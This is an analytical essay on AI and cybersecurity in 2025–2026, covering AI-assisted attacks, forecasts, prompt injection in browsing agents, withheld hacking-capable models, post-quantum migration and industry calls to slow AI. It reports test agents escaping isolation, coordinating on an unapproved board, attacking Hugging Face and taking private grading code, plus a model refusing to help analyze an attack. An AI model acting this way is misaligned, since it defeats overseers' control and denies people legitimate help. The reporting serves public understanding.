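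By then, several sites had repeated the claim that 80 percent of ransomware attacks used AI. On September 11, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The same day, Çelebi (2025) wrote on the site Dataconomy that only 20 percent of attacks did not use AI. TechRadar, which later reported the withdrawal, had run the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a post on a cloud company's blog dated November 6, still credited the "staggering" figure to MIT Sloan a week after MIT had removed it. Adding up the paper's tables would have revealed the problem.

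It is harder to tell what the claim led anyone to do. The paper recommended embracing AI in managing cyber risk and cited a post on Safe Security's own blog. But it also described AI tools alone as insufficient, so it did not go as far as many vendors. Gooding mentions a survey of 1,100 security leaders, paid for by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38 percent ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey does not show whether the paper contributed to that concern.

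### Fighting AI with AI

A year later vendors had much better evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. The World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) summarized Verizon's data for the following year, which showed that nearly a third of breaches began with a software flaw, more than began with stolen credentials. Verizon linked the change to hackers' use of AI to find flaws.

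The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers mostly combined security-testing software with cheap open models.

Vendors concluded that customers needed AI of their own. Palo Alto Networks' *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) describes how the company tested its product in a simulated network against an autonomous attacker from another company, Tenzai, and concludes that "We must fight AI with AI." Palo Alto Networks said it had improved the product as a result, but didn't publish how many attacks it had missed. In September George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, told a conference that "Every [attacker is] now operating with nation-state capabilities."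 CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) reports that he launched a set of AI models for defenders, made with Nvidia, in the same speech. MSSP Alert's *AI leaders urge AI-powered defense against rising cyber risks* (2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, giving a similar message at the same event.

Kurtz's best argument was about speed. CrowdStrike tracks how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to others, and he cited times of 62, 48 and 29 minutes for successive years. An analyst who has to wake up, log in and read an alert has little chance of acting in 29 minutes, and AI agents are faster than that. Defenders would therefore find it hard to do without some automatic response. He also pointed out that when AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face that July, its staff asked a commercial model to help analyze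 the attack and the model refused.

None of this shows that only AI can defend against AI. According to Martin, the NCSC found attackers exploiting only familiar weaknesses, with tools that offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, which contradicts Kurtz. If so, the old measures still work, because an AI agent can't use a flaw that the owner has already fixed, or log in with only a stolen password where the system uses two-factor authentication. But organizations can't put these measures off for as long as they used to. Vendors may be right that AI will help with them, since much of the work is finding flaws and installing fixes faster than people can. Even so, a firm with an old remote-access account still open should close it before buying a frontier defense system.

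### A forecast that can be wrong

The NCSC published its own forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on May 7, 2025. It uses words such as "likely" for fixed ranges of probability that British intelligence analysts share. "Unlikely", for example, means roughly 25 to 35 percent. The forecast also has an end date, so people can check it, unlike a claim of "not if but when".

| What the NCSC forecast | Its term | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
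|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of intrusions more effective, and attacks more frequent | Almost certain | 95% or more | Right, on the NCSC's own reports |
| The effect comes from improving existing methods, not from new ones | Highly likely | 80–90% | Right so far |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defenses lag | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Unclear, for lack of a measure |
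| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% | Arguably wrong |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defense | Remote chance | 5% or less | Right so far |

The NCSC's forecast about full automation was that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic described, people did remain in the loop, but they made only a handful of decisions. No human attacker directed the Hugging Face break-in, but it grew out of a company's own test, which is not the sort of attack the forecasters had in mind. It could still be argued that no criminal or state has carried out a fully automated attack.

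Forecasters often score themselves by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30 percent scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if the event happens, and 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. The four NCSC forecasts that can be scored, taken at the middle of their ranges, average about 0.13 if full automation has happened and 0.03 if it hasn't. Both scores are good, though two of the four forecasts were easy. Events given a 30 percent chance should happen about 30 percent of the time, so one miss of this kind doesn't show that the forecast was badly made.

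The NCSC has been less careful in its publicity. It has since issued a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which runs to 2028. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes its chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying it was "highly likely", meaning an 80 to 90 percent chance, that by then attackers would use AI against known flaws in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure. The subheading of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) stated that hackers "will" do this. In November the NCSC headlined its own press release, *Cyber chief*, with the claim that the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline left out the chance that this won't happen and the reminder that it depends on whether anybody replaces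 the old technology.

### Agents that read hostile pages

Companies also had to decide whether to release AI products that they knew attackers could manipulate. In 2025 several of them began offering agents that use a web browser on a person's behalf and can read email, compare flights and fill in booking forms. Perplexity released its Comet browser in July, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October.

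An AI agent can also read and follow instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page or an email. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It works because a language model takes in its owner's request and the text of the page as one stream of words, and has no reliable way to tell which words to obey. The danger depends on what the agent can reach. One that only summarizes news can be made to write a bad summary, but one logged in to a bank or a company's files can do much more harm. The World Economic Forum warned that poorly governed agents can accumulate excessive privileges.

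In December 2025 the NCSC and OpenAI reached nearly the same conclusion about prompt injection. The NCSC compared it with an older attack, in which people typed commands into a website form and the database behind it carried them out. Engineers could prevent that by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model doesn't make this separation, so the NCSC wrote that prompt injection might never be fully dealt with in the same way. OpenAI compared it to scams, which nobody expects to end, and described training an AI attacker to find weaknesses in Atlas before outsiders do.

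This inevitability claim deserves more trust than most because a company is making it about the failings of its own product. It leaves open how often attacks succeed, which varies widely. In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent with 123 attacks, of which 23.6 percent succeeded without special safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. If attempts were independent, an attacker making ten attempts at the 11.2 percent rate would have about a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.888¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. By November, Anthropic had a newer model on which an attacker with many tries succeeded in about 1 percent of cases, which the company still called a meaningful risk.

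The claim also depends on how freely the agent may act. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which the part that plans the work never reads untrusted text, so hostile words in an email can't change the plan. The system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test with a guarantee of security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The claim that prompt injection may never be solved therefore applies to agents that can read anything and do anything.

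Gartner, whose analysts had once called prevention futile, recommended a preventive measure in December 2025 in "Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now". Its analysts thought that the browsers' default settings put convenience ahead of security and that employees might send sensitive data to the companies behind the browsers. They advised firms to block the browsers until the risks were better understood. A firm that does this gives up some convenience but can change its mind later, whereas it can't undo the theft of a customer database.

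Software companies went ahead with browsing agents, and in January 2026 Google added one to Chrome for paying users in the United States. OpenAI and the NCSC both favored limiting what an agent may do without asking, which applies the "assume breach" principle to software that can take actions. That advice is sensible for anyone who has decided to use an agent, but it doesn't show that they had to use one.

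### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. These organizations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

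Anthropic said in its announcement of the program that, at the current rate of progress, such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who weren't committed to using them safely. It concluded that the time before others caught up was valuable and that defenders should have it, whereas many people who make the same prediction conclude that holding back is pointless. The American officials who kept encryption export controls in the 1990s reasoned much as Anthropic did.

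The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-run bank.

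The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. Other developers would have reached the same point around November if they had merely kept to the trend, so the seven months are not a measure of Mythos' lead over its rivals.

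At least one did so much sooner. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate the previous November. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out that spring, both substantially exceeded either rate. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The World Economic Forum's round-up that month mentioned that Anthropic had suspended new AI tools, but by November a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, was on general sale. Anthropic's forecast was right, partly because Anthropic acted on it by moving on to the next model.

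It is harder to tell whether the head start helped. In April, Horne told Sky News that models like Mythos were "warning shots" that exposed more vulnerabilities without finding new kinds of attack (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). By early November, he was describing suppliers that fixed hundreds of flaws in one update, and more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws. This roughly fits with defenders having fixed flaws before attackers could use them, though many of those fixes surely owed nothing to Glasswing. The "marked rise" came three weeks later, and it mostly involved cheap open models and old weaknesses.

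Attackers can also use each fix to find the flaw it repairs, so the benefit goes to those who install it quickly. The NCSC had already said in its 2025 forecast that flaws were first exploited within days of disclosure. On December 1, 2026, after two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarizes the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours, which few organizations can do today.

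AISI's tests support the main claim behind Glasswing, though calling a model too dangerous to sell is also excellent advertising, as Véliz's argument would suggest. Anthropic also gave up two months of sales to the general public, which a company that only wanted attention could have avoided.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

Most of the methods that let two computers agree on a secret key without already sharing one, such as RSA, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could solve them. Existing quantum computers are much too small and error-prone to do this, so the attack remains a prediction. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that are expected to be hard for quantum computers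 too.

Encrypted traffic is at risk before a quantum computer exists, because a spy agency can record it today and read it once it has one. This is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". For signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software, the deadline for replacement is the arrival of a quantum computer, because a signature forged in 2040 can't deceive someone who checked the original in 2026.

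Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, gave a simple rule for the secrets. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until somebody has a machine that can break the old encryption. An organization is already late if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years (x) and needs 5 years to migrate to post-quantum encryption (y), and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 27 years (z). Records it sends in the first two years are safe because their 25 years end by the time the computer arrives, but those it sends in the remaining three years are exposed. The number of exposed years is x + y − z, up to a maximum of y, so each year the hospital cuts from the migration protects one more year of records.

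Nobody knows z, but the rule requires only the probability that z is less than x + y. Many vendors instead respond to the uncertainty by announcing that the machine is certain to come. In a 2024 survey of 32 experts for the Global Risk Institute, the average estimated chance of such a machine within ten years was between 19 and 34 percent, depending on how the answers are interpreted. The table uses a constant chance of 3 percent a year, which gives 26 percent over ten years, near the middle of that range. It also uses a sceptic's rate of 1 percent a year. The lengths of time are illustrative.

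| Data | Secret for (x) | Migration (y) | x + y | Chance the machine comes sooner, at 3% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card number | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 22% | 8% |
| Business plans | 7 years | 5 years | 12 years | 31% | 11% |
| Medical records | 25 years | 5 years | 30 years | 60% | 26% |
| Names of a spy agency's informants | 50 years | 10 years | 60 years | 84% | 45% |

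Even sceptics should worry about the bottom two rows, because the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA has been shrinking. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a common form of RSA would take 20 million quantum bits, and in 2025 Gidney cut this to under a million. There are still good reasons for scepticism, since nobody has used Shor's method to factor a number of any practical size. In 2025 the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the published records by matching them with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog.

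The chance of harm is lower than the chance in the table, because somebody must also have recorded the data and think it worth time on a scarce machine. If the chance of that is 1 percent for a given hospital, the table's 60 percent becomes a 0.6 percent chance of harm. For the informants, it may be close to certain that somebody has recorded the data and would use the machine on it. The claim that "quantum computers will break everything" obscures how widely urgency differs between organizations.

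Government deadlines reflect this only roughly. In the United States, NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. That November it proposed phasing out the most common older keys after 2030 and banning the old public-key methods after 2035. In March 2025 the NCSC asked British organizations to work out by 2028 what they need to change, finish their most important migrations by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. The European Union's roadmap, from June 2025, calls for member states to start by the end of 2026 and to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. A migration that ends in 2035 has a y of about nine years, so if data must stay secret for 25 years, a quantum computer able to break the old methods could still expose some of it at any time before 2060.

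Migration to post-quantum encryption has gone fastest where users don't have to do anything. By October 2025 more than half of the human web traffic that reached Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, used post-quantum key agreement, because browser makers had switched it on. Ordinary encryption spread in the same way in the 2010s, once it became the default. Old industrial equipment and the digital signatures used to authenticate websites will take much longer to migrate.

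On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, the mathematics behind the main new post-quantum standards. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a quantum method that solves certain lattice problems much faster than previously thought possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method doesn't break the American standards. The group expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue migrating. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

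That advice is sound, because the new attack also needs a quantum computer, which would certainly break the old methods. The attack strengthens the case for combining an old and a new method, so that an attacker has to break both, and for keeping alternatives that don't depend on lattices. NIST had already standardized one such alternative for signatures in 2024 and chosen another as a backup for key agreement in 2025.

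That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography people use now, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). These discoveries are separate from Anthropic's work, and the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from them. Because such discoveries are possible, Mosca's z should stand for the time until anyone can break the old encryption by any means. Most forecasts of z have considered only how fast engineers can build quantum computers, but a mathematical discovery could come with much less warning.

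## AI companies call for a slower pace, 2026

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, judging that a few months' delay was worthwhile even if rivals soon caught up. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down, an idea he had called untenable in January.

### Four essays

In January Amodei wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself once there is enough data and computing power. He thought it had been "probably inevitable" since the invention of the transistor, and arguably since people learned to control fire. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. Authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" even if every company in the democracies held back, he wrote, and nobody had a way to make them stop.

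He did see room for a "slight moderation". If the United States and its allies denied autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, the autocracies would fall a few years behind. Democracies could then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules like those for airplanes. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", but he did not yet propose slowing development itself.

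In September Amodei proposed a slower pace, to be reached in three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need the government's help, since competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back a product. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He stressed that a slower pace did not mean halting the training of models.

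On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

| Claim | January | September to November |
|---|---|---|
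| Invention: someone will build it | "Probably inevitable" | Kept. He still assumed that many actors could build powerful AI |
| Spread: many others will have it | Likely, though chip controls can hold autocracies back for a few years | Kept, with the same exception |
| Pace: nobody can delay it much | Substantial slowing is "fundamentally untenable" | Dropped. He wanted to gain "an extra year or two" |
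| Futility: restraint changes nothing | If democracies hold back, autocracies carry on | Dropped for slowing, kept for stopping or pausing |

His position changed less than the phrases "fundamentally untenable" and "We must slow the pace" suggest. In January he expected chip controls to provide a lead of a few years, and the year or two he hoped to gain in September would fit within that lead. He reversed himself most clearly on agreements among democracies. In January he expected a mutual slowdown to fail because autocracies would not join it, but in September he proposed one.

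Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible had little support by November. He opposed one on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on whether a pause could work, and it assumes that authoritarian states would refuse to take part. In January he had called the idea that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but he did not apply the same caution to the belief that nobody would slow down.

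### Two reasons for slowing

Amodei's first reason in September was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In January he had written that AI wrote much of Anthropic's code, that the loop had started and that it would speed up over the following months. He had also guessed that in one to two years a generation of AI might build the next by itself. The faster progress fit his forecast, and he drew a new conclusion from it.

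METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices in the fall. In November it found that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to soon.

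His second reason was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. METR investigated in August, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. OpenAI said that five agents had also run commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

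Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried about what more skilled agents could do if they behaved the same way. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period ends in September 2027, but the estimate concerns what a swarm could do, so it would not be disproved if no such attack happened by then.

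A sceptic could accept all of this and still want better-sealed test environments instead of slower progress. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems that summer after a misconfigured test left them connected to the internet, and a company can fix a configuration without slowing development. Amodei answers that companies need time to understand why the models behave this way at all. That is a reasonable argument for delay, but it depends on his judgment that a year or two would make a large difference.

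Both reasons explain why slowing had become more desirable, but they don't address the objection he had raised in January, that autocracies would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. Greater danger makes a technology easier to control only if it also changes what other people are willing to do.

Amodei also defended his earlier opposition, writing that slowing AI "made little sense" when the idea came up in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong.

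This argument is convincing about laboratory research but much less so about institutions. Training evaluators, writing laws, negotiating with China and designing ways to inspect data centers all take years, and none of them requires a dangerous model. In June, Amodei had complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. He wrote in September that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", which was just as true in 2023.

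In June he had cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain why he had asked only for transparency in earlier years. He may be right that by 2026 people knew enough about AI to control it and were still able to. But he described slowing as premature in 2023, untenable in January 2026 and urgent by September.

### The letter and the endorsements

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter whose phrase Amodei later took up. The number of signers eventually reached 1,386 and included the OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control" them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

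The signers described the obstacle much as Amodei had in January. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. Amodei had treated the missing enforcement mechanism as a reason slowing could not work, but the signers treated it as something governments and engineers could build. One signer commented that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

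The letter showed that many of the people who build these systems wanted the option to slow down. Their employers' intentions became clearer after Amodei published his essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it almost at once, as Murphy (2026) reported on September 12 in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The three men also called for government-backed oversight, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call for a slowdown too.

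The evidence of danger changed before September, but expectations of how rivals would behave changed mostly afterward, partly in response to Amodei. His January forecast that others would carry on was partly about his own company, one of the leaders in the race. That forecast became less certain when he said that Anthropic would accept evaluators and wanted to slow down. In the case of the five laboratories, such an announcement can raise each director's trust in the others.

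But the endorsements, like Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter, required little sacrifice. An executive who expects no agreement loses nothing by praising one, and may gain a reputation for caution. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, even sincere endorsements won't change what they do until somebody enforces a rule. Amodei seems to have thought enforcement was necessary, since he asked for a law in November.

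### "A gift to China" and other objections

President Trump reacted to the September essay by declaring on social media that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the free, downloadable (open-weight) model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would endanger both. No one can recall an open-weight model after something goes wrong, so such models fit badly with a system of inspections and tests before release. China already leads in open-weight models, and people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

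Leavy complained that the plan would keep the genie "firmly inside the bottle". Others in the debates over encryption and AI had used the image to say that the technology was already out, but Leavy objected because he assumed American rules could keep it in. His argument is about who should have the technology and does not support the view that restraint is futile. It is also strongest against restrictions on open-weight models, and a waiting period for the most advanced models would not necessarily include such restrictions.

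According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Some evidence supports him. Anthropic had already accepted embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden it less than its competitors. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under this bill the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

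By the end of November Amodei was asking for more than that. He wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an often critical commentary. The charge of capture also fits the proposed speed limit poorly, because the limit would bind a company that had just trained a model more capable than anyone else's, and in November 2026 that company was often Anthropic.

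Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies should have no part in setting the pace. He thought Amodei was sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public", and he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He also wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable.

Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's best argument was that bank supervisors have power only because the government sends them and can impose large fines. Without that backing, he expected evaluators to fail as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did when it approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what colleagues at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job at the company, and one who earns as much will probably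 depend on the same investors as the company.

Karpf was unfair to say that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at every leading company, and in June he had wanted the government to have the power to block models. But until Congress passes a law, Anthropic's evaluators are in the position Karpf described, and the company can withdraw their access at any time.

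Advocates of a full halt thought the plan far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour and wrote, "You need to stop the car!" He had first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the November essay.

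In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argued that the bill would outlaw systems people already use, because it also covers AI with certain "precursor" traits. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This is close to Amodei's fourth principle, a speed limit meant to prevent full self-improvement. Casar and Amodei disagree about whether AI should have any part in building its successors, but both assume that a law can affect this.

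### An accord, a hotline and four bills

On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their most advanced systems, internal audits, external audits, and board scrutiny. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, and that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

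The accord did not commit anyone to a slower pace. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord still matters a little for the futility claim, because the administration, which had spent 2025 attacking AI rules, now accepted that companies needed outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it as a step toward embedded evaluators across the industry.

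During a Chinese state visit that month, the White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963, following the Cuban missile crisis, but the hotline reduced the chance that a misunderstanding would start a war. An AI hotline might likewise stop one government from mistaking an accident like the one at Hugging Face for an attack.

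Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals to regulate it, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The table adds the Sanders and Casar bill.

| Proposal | Backers | What sets it apart |
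|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Includes one Republican | Evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended harm to outsiders, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar | Bans superintelligence, pauses advanced development and creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

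The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the fall of 2028. In January 2026 Amodei thought that AI might be building its successors by itself in one to two years, or by January 2028 at the latest. If he is right, the act's limit on the pace of development would take effect after the acceleration it is meant to prevent. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

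### Six weeks and 14 days

In the meantime, Anthropic acted on its own, delaying pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if Anthropic's safety work was not good enough by then. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

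*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a substantial commercial sacrifice but a small slowdown. If AI help has doubled a company's speed, as METR's finding roughly suggests, a company that stopped all research for six weeks would need only six more weeks to reach the point its old speed would have taken it to. Anthropic delayed only pre-training, so it lost less progress than it would have by stopping all research.

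Anthropic promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to improve future models. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

A waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers go on working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them k times as fast. In a wait of w days, they do work that would have taken w/k days with the new model, so they lose

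w × (1 − 1/k) days

Häggström supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The table shows the total delay from six waits.

| Wait after each model | New model makes research 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | Upper limit, however fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's promise) | 28 days | 56 days | 84 days |
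| 60 days | 120 days | 240 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 180 days | 360 days | 540 days |

Anthropic's promise would gain less than three months at best. Even the 90-day wait would gain the extra year Amodei hoped for only if each new model tripled the speed of research. Under the formula, though, the wait would slow progress most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when he thinks delay matters most. Anthropic could also use the time to test the model before relying on it.

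Nobody appears to have measured a slowdown in AI progress by early December, and most available evidence suggests the opposite. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. On November 18, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. OpenAI had released a new flagship a few days earlier. Companies trained these models before or soon after the September essay, so the releases show little about current training. Any effect of Anthropic's delay should appear in the spring of 2027, when the next model would otherwise have been ready.

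### Would China simply keep going?

In January, Amodei based his argument against slowing down on the prediction that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI. They might, but how much that matters depends on how fast they could develop it.

Epoch AI compared two data centers in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

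At 7 percent of the capacity, a training run takes about 14 times as long, so a three-month run in Tennessee would take about three and a half years in Inner Mongolia. Chinese engineers would not have to wait that long, because training methods improve every year. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the slowest published estimate, the Chinese site could match the three-month run after about 2.4 years. If it falls 60-fold a year, the fastest estimate, the site could do so after about eight months. These figures compare single sites, and Chinese companies could link several or rent chips abroad. Still, the figures suggest that an American delay of six weeks, or even six months, would not necessarily give China the lead.

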